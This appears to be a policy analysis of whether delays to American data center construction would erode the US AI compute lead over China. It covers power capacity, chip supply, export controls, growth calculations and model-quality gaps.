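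China has added generating capacity more slowly in 2026. Total capacity reached 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), so the country added about 270 gigawatts in ten months. pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025) gives a total of 3,750 gigawatts for October 2025, which implies that China added about 400 gigawatts in the same months of that year. Most of the slowdown was in solar. Chinese developers often finish projects at the end of the year. If they match the 140 gigawatts they added in the last two months of 2025, China will have added about 410 gigawatts in 2026.

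American developers added 53 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned to add 86 in 2026, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). They are unlikely to add that much. Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that they opened 11.5 gigawatts of large solar farms by the end of June, about a quarter of the large solar capacity planned for the year.

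| Capacity | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW |
| Added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Added in 2026 | About 270 GW by October | 86 GW planned for the year |
| Latest total | 4,160 GW | About 1,320 GW in early 2025 |

China and the United States count electricity capacity differently. The American figure for 2025 includes 15 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it, while China reports batteries separately. The American figure also covers only large installations, but China's includes rooftop solar panels. Excluding the batteries raises the 2025 ratio of China's figure to the American one from about 10 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Adding American rooftop solar would lower it.

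China's lead over the United States is much smaller in added electricity generation than in added generating capacity. The China Electricity Council, an industry association, reported that Chinese plants generated 488 billion more kilowatt-hours in 2025 than in 2024, according to Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), whose title mistranslates the council's name. That increase averages 56 gigawatts over the year, about a tenth of the 543 gigawatts of new capacity. Most of the new plants were solar or wind farms, many opened partway through the year, and the country's average plant ran for 312 fewer hours than in 2024.

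Still, 56 gigawatts is nearly twice the capacity of all the AI data centers in the world at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates at about 30 gigawatts. But China's electricity consumption also rose by about 500 billion kilowatt-hours, so other customers used nearly all the additional electricity. To have more power available for AI, China has to increase supply faster than factories, electric cars and air conditioners increase demand.

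China's major power companies invested 4.7 trillion yuan (about $660 billion) in power plants from 2021 to 2025, more than two and a half times as much as in the previous five years, according to the council. Investment has begun to shift toward transmission. In the first eight months of 2025, spending on power plants rose 0.5 percent, to 499 billion yuan, while spending on grids rose 14 percent, to 380 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity up 18 pct* (2025). Grid investment for the whole year was about $90 billion.

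These grids let China move power from the sunny, windy west to the crowded east. About a fifth of the electricity used in China now crosses a provincial border. Morgan Stanley expects China to spend another $560 billion on its grid through 2030, according to Particle.news' *Cheap Power From China’s Expanding Grid Recasts the AI Race*.

### The case for a Chinese advantage

In the most quoted forecast, Goldman Sachs analysts expect China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, triple the expected needs of all the world's data centers (Murtaugh, 2025, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in AI*). The forecast holds only if China keeps adding power plants faster than its factories, cars and data centers add demand. BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's research arm, projects that China will add more than 3,400 gigawatts of capacity over five years, almost six times as much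 as the United States.

Goldman reportedly found that American spare capacity had fallen from 26 percent to 19 percent in five years. A national margin of 19 percent would still be above the usual target, but a surplus in one region cannot always reach a data center in another. Goldman found that eight of the 13 regional grids were already at or below critical levels of spare capacity in November 2025, and two months later it warned that almost all would be by 2030.

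David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai who studies Chinese electricity, calls connecting a new data center to the grid "a non-issue in China." In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), he said that the country's reserve margin had never dropped below 80 to 100 percent, compared with about 15 percent in American regions. He said officials welcome data centers as a way to use extra power and could run idle coal plants if AI's power demand grew faster than wind and solar.

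Fishman's margin probably exaggerates how much power China could spare at peak hours. China had 3,690 gigawatts of nameplate capacity at the end of August 2025, and demand peaked at 1,508 gigawatts that summer. The margin would be 145 percent if every plant could run at full power at once. Applying PJM's percentages to China's wind and solar farms, and its coal percentage to everything else, leaves about 2,010 gigawatts, a margin of about a third. This is only a rough estimate because PJM's percentages reflect American weather and plants.

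Even so, China would have about 280 gigawatts to spare after setting aside a 15 percent reserve, which makes Goldman's forecast of 400 gigawatts by 2030 look plausible.

A national surplus doesn't guarantee power everywhere. China had a series of power shortages in 2021 and 2022, even though by Fishman's measure it had nearly twice the capacity it needed. The China Electricity Council expected supplies to be tight in some regions in the summer of 2026.

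China's government is trying to plan data centers and power plants together. Its annual work report in March 2026 endorsed coordinating computing with power generation. One project was supposed to send desert solar power straight to a computing center. Investors became so excited about it that Datang International, a power company with a stake in the project, had to calm them. Datang was investing only in the power plant and said it had no combined project in operation, according to Global Neighbours.

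Chinese data centers can also get cheap electricity. Some pay less than half the American rate, Particle.news reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, and local governments offer subsidies of up to 50 percent to those that use Chinese chips.

The discount is worth less than it seems. Judging by the Carnegie model, halving the price of electricity would add only about 2 percent to the value of an American data center. Huawei's 2025 chips are also so much less efficient than Nvidia's latest that a data center using them would spend about 25 percent more on electricity per unit of computing, even at half the American price. Newer Huawei chips seem to be much more efficient at running trained models, so the subsidy could save a meaningful amount there.

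The more valuable advantage is speed. A developer in Inner Mongolia who gets power when the building is ready does not face the wait for power that American companies will pay a great deal to avoid.

### The case that American power is less scarce than it looks

American utilities are out of practice at building. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Fortune (2026) that electricity demand barely grew for about 25 years, so they had little reason to build. Demand is now growing again. Data centers account for about half the growth, and electric vehicles, electric heating and new factories account for the rest.

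As a result, PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, and the Texas grid operator forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress. Federal policy adds to the problem. Bloomberg reports that President Trump's opposition to renewable energy has contributed to cancellations and delays of clean power projects.

In a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than people think. One reason to agree is that AI companies can afford very expensive electricity. An H100 chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment use about 1.3 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 13 cents an hour, while the chip rents for $2.40. An owner would do better to pay three times the normal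 price for power than to leave the chip idle.

Epoch AI considered a hypothetical national project that combined American AI companies' computing resources. It similarly found that the government could supply enough power for an enormous training run, and that electricity wouldn't limit the project more than chips would "for a while." This assumes a level of federal support that private developers don't have.

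Developers could also split one training run among several data centers, so that no local grid has to supply all the power. In each step of training, every data center would process part of a batch of data, and the centers would combine their results before updating the model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* presents a design for a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites. This approach requires fast connections between the sites, and Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try it.

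Companies already generate power on site. Musk's company xAI rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis data center because the wait for grid power was too long, even though the generators cost far more to run than a large gas plant. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, a developer with its own generators and batteries might avoid the grid altogether because connecting would mean paying for upgrades it may never need. When utilities study such a site, they assume the worst case, in which all its equipment draws power at once.

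But turbines are scarce, and air permits and pipelines can also delay on-site power, as they did for Project Jupiter in New Mexico.

Another approach is to use the existing grid more fully. Utilities build for the few hours of peak demand, so many plants and lines have spare capacity at other times. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that about 100 gigawatts of new data centers could connect without new plants or grid upgrades if they used less power during peak hours, according to CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. Anthropic expected American AI to need at least half that much, 50 gigawatts, by 2028.

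The data centers would give up little electricity. They would cut their use by an average of 25 percent, for two hours at a time and fewer than 200 hours a year. Over 175 hours, that would save as much electricity as shutting down completely for 44 hours, or 0.5 percent of the year. During those hours, they could run on batteries or generators, postpone some training, or move work to another region.

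The estimate assumes that data center operators, most of whom have traditionally demanded nearly constant power, would accept such interruptions and that utilities would trust them to cut back on time. Varun Sivaram, who wrote the CFR article, also runs Emerald AI, a company that sells software for managing such cutbacks. Because the estimate covers whole regions, it cannot show whether the substation next to a particular site has spare capacity.

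S&P Global is less optimistic. It estimates that the United States has about 70 gigawatts of surplus capacity in the hours when supply is tightest, while developers have asked to connect about 85 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. Serving those data centers reliably would take about 100 gigawatts, leaving the country about 30 gigawatts short. Much of the surplus is also in different regions from the planned data centers. Flexible data centers would need less capacity when supply is tightest, but they wouldn't solve this regional mismatch.

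The evidence supports a position between Musk's and Epoch AI's. Difficulty getting electricity delays some American data centers and raises the cost of many, but companies have kept finding ways to get it. For example, Colossus 2, the giant data center run by Musk's company, increased its computing power by about a third after August 2026.

### Which input is the binding constraint

The number of AI chips a country can run is limited by its chip supply or its power supply, whichever supports fewer chips. Suppose a country has enough power for ten million chips but can get only one million. Doubling its power supply would not let it run any more chips, but doubling its chip supply would let it run two million.

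China is adding far more power than the AI chips it designs will need. Its chip designers will produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data center, running all of them would take about 2.3 gigawatts, not counting cooling. That is about 4 percent of the average power China added in 2025.

Goldman's projected surplus of 400 gigawatts is far more than China could use for AI. Using all of it to run chips like Horinger's would take about 190 million H100-equivalents. Even with very rapid growth in memory production, Huawei might make only 18 million in 2030. A surplus of 100 gigawatts would therefore be just as useful to Chinese AI developers this decade as one of 400.

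In the United States, the supplies of chips and power are much more closely matched. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If 72 percent went to American data centers, the same share as in recent years, those chips would need about 14 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. Sightline expected the country to add about 12 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026. Both numbers are too uncertain to show whether chips or power are scarcer, and the answer probably varies by company and region. Samantha Gross of Brookings told Bloomberg that the constraint is now "availability of power" rather than chips.

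Where she is right, each gigawatt of data centers that opens late would keep about 1.2 million H100-equivalents out of use until it opened, assuming Colossus 2's efficiency, unless the owner installed the chips somewhere else. That is slightly more than China's entire domestic production for 2026. The delay would shrink the American lead only by slowing the United States, because China's spare electricity would not give it any more chips in the meantime.

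### If China gets enough chips

The energy argument is most convincing as a warning about the 2030s. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, and China is already building them. If China solves its chip shortage, it could start using the new chips almost immediately, while the United States might need most of a decade to catch up on electricity supply.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. The follower has plenty of power but few chips, while the leader has many chips but is short of power. All figures are in millions of equally good chips.

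| Year | Follower's chips | Chips it can power | Chips it runs | Leader's chips | Chips it can power | Chips it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 100 | 6 | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 60 | 22 | 22 |

The follower's surplus power looks useless for the first several years. But in year 7, the leader runs fewer chips than the follower, despite having twice as many. If the leader waited until then to respond, it would be too late, because the power plants it needed would take years to build.

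Fishman thinks the American system prepares badly for this kind of problem. He says most investors want a return within three to five years, but a power project can take a decade to build and pay off. The Chinese state directs money to power projects before demand arrives and accepts that some will fail.

For the warning to come true, China would have to overcome its limits on memory and advanced chipmaking, and its electricity surplus would have to last. China's electricity use has been growing by about 5 percent a year, and the country is adding capacity more slowly than it did in 2025.

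For China's surplus to give it an advantage, American power would also have to stay scarce. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) count about 333 gigawatts of planned power plants at the start of 2025, of which developers canceled less than 5 percent that year. Most were clean power projects, so their effective capacity is much lower than that total, and many could still be late. Even so, the United States could have far more power than it does now by the time China has enough chips.

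If the warning is right, the most urgent task for the United States is to build power plants and transmission lines, and a data center moratorium does not forbid either. A short pause could give utilities time to catch up, but a long or widespread one could discourage construction, because companies hesitate to build power plants for customers who may never arrive. Taylor and Reolfi already list uncertainty about data center demand among the obstacles to new gas and coal plants.

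## How much a delay would narrow the American lead

Premise 3 is that a delay would make the United States lose a large part of its lead over China, and that the loss would be hard to make up. A simple calculation can test this, using a starting point, a growth rate and a length of delay.

### The basic calculation

Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute is located in the United States and 10 percent in China. These shares cover all installed compute, built up since 2022. The American lead in yearly additions is about twice as large. If the United States received 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, that would be about 15 times what all Chinese chip designers will produce. A delay affects only the additions, because existing chips keep running.

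The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, installed compute will eventually grow at the same rate. The calculation therefore assumes that compute grows 2.5-fold a year in both countries, which is generous to China. It also assumes that companies install every chip they buy, that chips kept out of American data centers go unused, and that an American delay does not make China's compute grow faster.

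| After one year | United States | China | Ratio | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 180 | 25 | 7.2 | 26 months |
| A tenth of American additions lost | 169 | 25 | 6.8 | 25 months |
| Half of American additions lost | 126 | 25 | 5.0 | 21 months |
| All American additions lost | 72 | 25 | 2.9 | 14 months |

The lead in months equals 12 times the logarithm of the ratio, divided by the logarithm of 2.5.

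If the United States added no capacity for a year, the ratio of its capacity to China's would fall by more than half. The American lead would shrink by exactly 12 months, because China would continue to grow during that year while the United States did not. A total freeze would have to last about 26 months for China to catch up.

Losing a tenth of the chips it would add in one year would set the United States back only about 25 days. Even if opponents blocked a tenth of the additions every year, the delay would level off at about six weeks, because the missing chips would never exceed a tenth of the growing total.

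New York's pause halted about 7 percent of the capacity that Sightline expected the country to add in 2026, so a tenth of a year's additions is a reasonable upper estimate for its effect. Cancellations across the country could total more. Losing a quarter of a year's additions would set the United States back about two months.

### Whether the loss would last

The lasting effect of a one-year freeze depends on how construction resumes. If American compute starts growing 2.5-fold a year again from 72 units, its ratio to Chinese compute stays at 2.9 and the United States never regains the 12 months it lost.

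But companies might resume the additions they had planned, 270 units in the second year and 675 in the third. The United States would then have 342 units against China's 63 after two years, and 1,017 against 156 after three. The lead would recover to more than 24 months, because the 108 missing units would be a shrinking share of the American total. If companies could also install the missing units, the United States would regain its full lead.

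After a short freeze, companies could probably resume most of their planned data center construction. Chip factories are mostly outside the United States and would keep running, although their owners might sell the chips made during the freeze to other countries. During a long freeze, suppliers that lost their biggest customers would probably build fewer factories, so the loss of computing capacity would last longer.

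### Which assumptions rescue the argument

| Changed assumption | Total freeze needed for China to draw level |
|---|---|
| None | 26 months |
| China's compute grows only 1.6-fold a year | 50 months |
| American companies build half of the missing capacity abroad | China never draws level |
| China puts two-thirds of its compute into one project, which competes with the largest American AI developer | 8 months |
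| A power shortage cuts American growth to 1.5-fold a year from 2029 | None; China draws level in late 2032 |

The slower rate of Chinese growth is probably more accurate. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million more during the year. Without foreign chips, China's total would grow about 1.6-fold.

Growth in AI compute may also slow worldwide. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that yearly growth will fall from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the machines that print advanced chips are scarce. It projects that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's share because Chinese chips are less efficient.

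The slower compute is growing, the less a pause would set the United States back. If compute were growing 1.25-fold a year, a one-year freeze would leave the country with a fifth less than it would otherwise have had. At 2.5-fold growth, the shortfall would be three-fifths. Opponents of delay are therefore right that a pause now would set the country back more than the same pause a few years later.

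Building abroad protects the lead only if American companies keep control of the chips. Suppose they rebuild half of the missing capacity in other countries, giving them 126 units, but a tenth of the missing chips end up in data centers that rent to Chinese developers. Those developers would then have about 36 units instead of 25, and the American lead would fall from 21 months to 16. Leaving half of the year's chips unused would reduce the lead by the same amount.

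The US government has recently made this much harder. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reports that rules issued on November 16 prohibit Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they are not allowed to buy. The rules also require licenses for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If the government enforces these rules, they will protect the American lead during a pause and limit the rented compute that Chinese developers now depend on.

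A power shortage looks like the most serious threat in the table, since China would catch up in late 2032 even without a freeze. A one-year freeze before 2029 would move that date to early 2031, and the United States would have no spare electricity to make up for the delay.

But the shortage supports the argument only if China can get enough chips to keep its compute growing 2.5-fold a year. One unit was worth about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so China would have to add about 117 million in 2030 alone, more than six times Huawei's output in the most favorable forecast.

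### One Chinese project against many American companies

Developers compete with the compute they can use, which may be a small part of their country's total. This point is central to *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's defense of its widely read 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The group estimated that the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and it expected these shares to change little through 2027.

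In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and soon has 10 percent of the world's compute in a single national project. American companies keep competing with one another, and the largest has 15 to 20 percent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project, although the United States as a whole has five times as much compute as China. The group forecasts that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028, partly by stealing American research and finished models.

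If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, an American lead of 1.5 to 2 times equals about five to nine months of growth. A national freeze of that length would eliminate the lead.

The result is similar with newer data. OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the largest American developer has 12 units and a Chinese national project has two-thirds of China's 10 units, or 6.7, the American lead is about eight months. A one-year freeze would put China ahead, but losing a tenth of a year's additions would still shorten the lead by less than a month.

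So far, China does not seem to have pooled its compute on this scale. VNET's campus in Ulanqab, one of the country's largest, has only about 6 percent of China's compute.

American developers could also concentrate their compute, even during a freeze. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute, all American, together use less than half of the world's total. The rest runs other services, including social media recommendations. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. If the leading developer doubled its share to 24 units by outbidding other customers, its lead over the Chinese project would grow to about 17 months without new construction. Those customers would bear much of the burden of the freeze.

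Critics of the forecast argue that China has more engineers and more electricity. The AI Futures Project replies that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, even a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, so having two to four times as many researchers would not make up for China's shortage of compute. The scenario leaves out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could change the forecast far more than any moratorium because the best chips come from there.

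The forecast's weakest point is its timing. The group expects AI systems to begin rapidly improving AI research in 2027 or 2028, while China is still short of chips, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s. Anyone who accepts the forecast's dates has good reason to fear a national freeze in the next two years, but little reason to fear a pause like New York's.

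### Chip sales compared with delay

The United States could also shrink its lead by selling China chips. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has faster memory.

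*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could produce annually until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. To avoid exaggerating the effect, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice the median forecast. Epoch AI's lower forecast for Huawei strengthens the conclusion for 2026, though smuggled memory could help China reach that level of production by 2028.

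Three million H200s equal about 15 units at the scale of 2026. Selling them to China would give it 40 units at the end of the year instead of 25, and the American lead would fall from 26 months to about 20. Blocking a tenth of American construction would shorten the lead by less than one month. A delay would have to stop more than 60 percent of a year's American additions to shorten it as much as the chip sale would. The same sale in 2027 would have a smaller effect, because both countries would have more compute, but it would still shorten the lead by nearly three months.

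McGuire warned that if four Chinese companies split the chips equally, each could build a data center with 750,000 H200s, nearly three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. That comparison is out of date because Colossus 2 has since grown to about twice the size of the data centers he described.

The rules that followed made sales of three million chips unlikely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of license applications. It also limits shipments of each chip to China to half the number shipped to American customers. Selling China three million H200s would therefore require selling six million to American customers, close to the 6.75 million AI chips of all kinds that McGuire assumed Nvidia would make in 2026.

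Nvidia has delivered few H200 chips to China. On July 14, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Those 20,000 chips shortened the American lead by less than two days.

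More Nvidia chips could reach China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American license is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. But Nvidia said in August that it was not counting on any revenue from data center chips in China, and its November forecast also excluded China, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026).

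China's government is also limiting chip imports, even though its developers are short of compute. McGuire thought its earlier refusal to allow imports of a weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. The continued limits suggest that the government also wants to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales.

McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026. The act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the ban on selling Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China. He also expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

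### Scott Alexander's comparison

In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander makes a similar comparison for AI safety laws, such as requirements that companies publish safety plans and test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, giving it a lead of one to two years.

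Alexander estimates that the required tests would directly cost each company about $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a leading model. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He allows another 1 percent for future rules, such as outside audits and devices that report a chip's location. A 2 percent cost would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold, a loss equal to about eight days of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

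He contrasts this with chip exports, citing projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stops, 10 times as much if it continues, and about twice as much if Washington also allows large sales of advanced chips. These ratios describe yearly additions, so they can't be compared directly with Alexander's tenfold figure for the American lead in total compute. Sales on that scale would take years to reduce the total lead to twofold. Still, he is right that people who worry about losing to China should worry more about chip sales than about safety tests.

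Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that the direct cost of a rule is a poor measure of how much it slows a company. Facebook's legal department has about 2.5 percent of its employees but, the essay argues, holds back the business by far more than that. Rules also tend to accumulate, and they may put off talented researchers. Some of Alexander's readers at Astral Codex Ten objected that 1 percent was far too low for chip tracking, which would require changes throughout the industry, or for a legal limit on the compute used in training.

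These are good reasons to doubt the 2 percent figure. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, the American lead would shrink by only about three months.

Alexander's conclusion doesn't apply to a national moratorium, which would reduce the American lead far more than safety tests would. It applies better to short local pauses, where the direct loss is also small. But the objection about hidden losses applies to these pauses too. If one state's pause makes developers hesitate in ten others, the total loss is much larger than the capacity the pause blocks directly.

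### What waiting is worth

Two things would limit how much a delay narrows the American lead, though neither is a strong argument for a moratorium. The first is that AI chips improve quickly. Epoch AI finds that they have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a company that waits a year to buy gets about 30 percent more computing for the same money.

In the example, a one-year freeze would keep America from adding 108 units. If companies spent that money a year later, it would buy 140 units. Together with the 270 already planned for that year, these would bring the country's total to 482, more than the 450 it would have had without a freeze.

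This is unrealistic for a whole country because chipmakers would have to deliver 50 percent more chips than planned in the second year. ABC News reports that they are already struggling to meet demand. The country would also lose a year of computing on the delayed chips. Waiting doesn't always save money for companies that rent chips, either. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

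The benefit is more realistic for a single site. Because the chips go in last, a data center that opens a year late can open with better ones. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, had shipped. A site with a fixed supply of electricity could do more computing with newer chips than if it had opened on time.

The AI investment boom could also end in a financial collapse. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year and takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the boom. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Bank of England had warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

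Lenders finance data centers because they expect customers to pay for the computing. If revenue is lower than expected, lenders may charge more or stop lending. Developers would then abandon unfinished sites and cancel orders, and suppliers would cut production.

If American compute started at 72 units, grew 2.5-fold a year for two years, and then a crash stopped its growth for two years, it would end at 450 units. Growing 1.8-fold a year for all four years would bring it to 756. These rates are invented, but they show how slower but steadier growth could leave a country with more compute.

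But a moratorium is a poor way to prevent a crash. Local opponents don't pick which projects to fight by how much debt the projects carry, and a pause can push a weak developer closer to default, because a company that has borrowed to build a data center still owes interest while the building stands empty.

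## Whether more computing power brings strategic advantage

Premise 4, that a lead in compute brings strategic advantage, assumes that developers turn the extra chips into better models, that businesses and government agencies use those models, and that this use strengthens the country against its rivals. A country can be ahead at one of these stages and behind at another. The United States has far more compute than China, but its lead in model quality is smaller, and some analysts think it has no lead in using the models.

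### What extra compute buys

With more compute, developers can train models with more parameters on more data, which usually improves performance. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes most past gains in AI to more compute. But each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount, so a developer with five times its rival's compute may have only a modestly better model.

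Experiments also use a lot of compute. Researchers test many training methods on small models, then use the few that work to train the large one. A better method gets more out of every chip, so one experiment can improve every later model.

Finally, compute determines how many copies of a finished model can work at once. If two countries have the same model but one has five times as many chips to run it, that country can have five times as many agents writing software or looking for security flaws. It keeps this advantage even if its rival steals the model, because the rival still needs chips to run it.

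A developer that is short of compute can protect its training runs by serving fewer customers. Delays in building American data centers might therefore slow the spread of AI through the economy before they affect the best models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best estimates of the gap between models are in months. They come from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score; the US government's AI testing center, CAISI; and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose estimate appears in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Some compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models, so this comparison is a rough substitute for comparing the two countries.

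| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, via The Decoder | By July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

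The performance gap between US and Chinese AI models looks small in percent, but the percentage depends on how hard the test is. If both countries' models can answer nearly every question, their scores will be close however much they differ on harder work. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October.

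Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time in one evaluator's tests of building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it lagged the best American models in the hacking tests that British and American testing centers reported a week later in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

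Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese commentary based mainly on users' experience, also found that the gap depends on the task. It judged that Chinese models had nearly caught up at ordinary conversation in Chinese and at reading documents, but would need another one to two years for long, complicated programming jobs.

Even the estimates in months need care, because the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI found a four-month gap between open-weight and closed models, which corresponded to eight points on its index. It also found that the best models had been gaining 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Progress among the best models therefore seems to have sped up. If so, the same gap in ability can amount to fewer months.

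By any of these measures, the American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in compute, which equals about two years of growth. Competing American developers divide the country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. Chinese developers have also rented American chips abroad and learned from American models. Nobody has shown that the two leads would stay in proportion, but if they did, losing a month of growth in compute would shorten the lead in models by about a week.

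### What Chinese developers say about compute

Chinese developers still say the compute shortage is a serious problem. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge." Anthropic wants tighter restrictions on those chips, so it had a reason to choose that remark, but news reports from November 2026 give more specific evidence.

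If Moonshot loses all access to computing abroad, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters article based on unnamed sources. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then not arrive until mid-2027. Nvidia chips in other countries were reportedly crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The new American rules on renting chips abroad apply to data centers that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s, which is very little for a developer of Moonshot's size.

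Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters in November. The Business Times reports that the new rules could delay the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model a quarter of that size and says a new design lets it perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

If Moonshot's estimate is right, compute strongly affects how fast a developer can improve its models. Clever design can partly make up for a shortage, as Z.AI's smaller model suggests, but Z.AI still wants to train the bigger one.

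### The case that a small lead could become decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so great that no rival can resist the leader or catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), used it to mean an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. Premise 4 requires a much weaker advantage, a lasting ability to get one's way against a rival. But the claim that "China wins," taken literally, requires something close to Bostrom's version.

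Anthropic argues in a paper that the next two years could settle which country has the advantage. It expects AI to be capable of transforming the economy by 2028 and describes two ways the competition could go.

In the first scenario, the United States stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese developers' access to rented compute, and prevents them from copying American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China can't match them until 2029 or 2030. The lead deters aggression, attracts allies and scientists, and gives democracies time to set the rules for AI.

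In the second, the United States leaves those gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese companies also sell cheap, good-enough AI to much of the world from their own data centers, which gives the Chinese government influence over the countries that depend on them.

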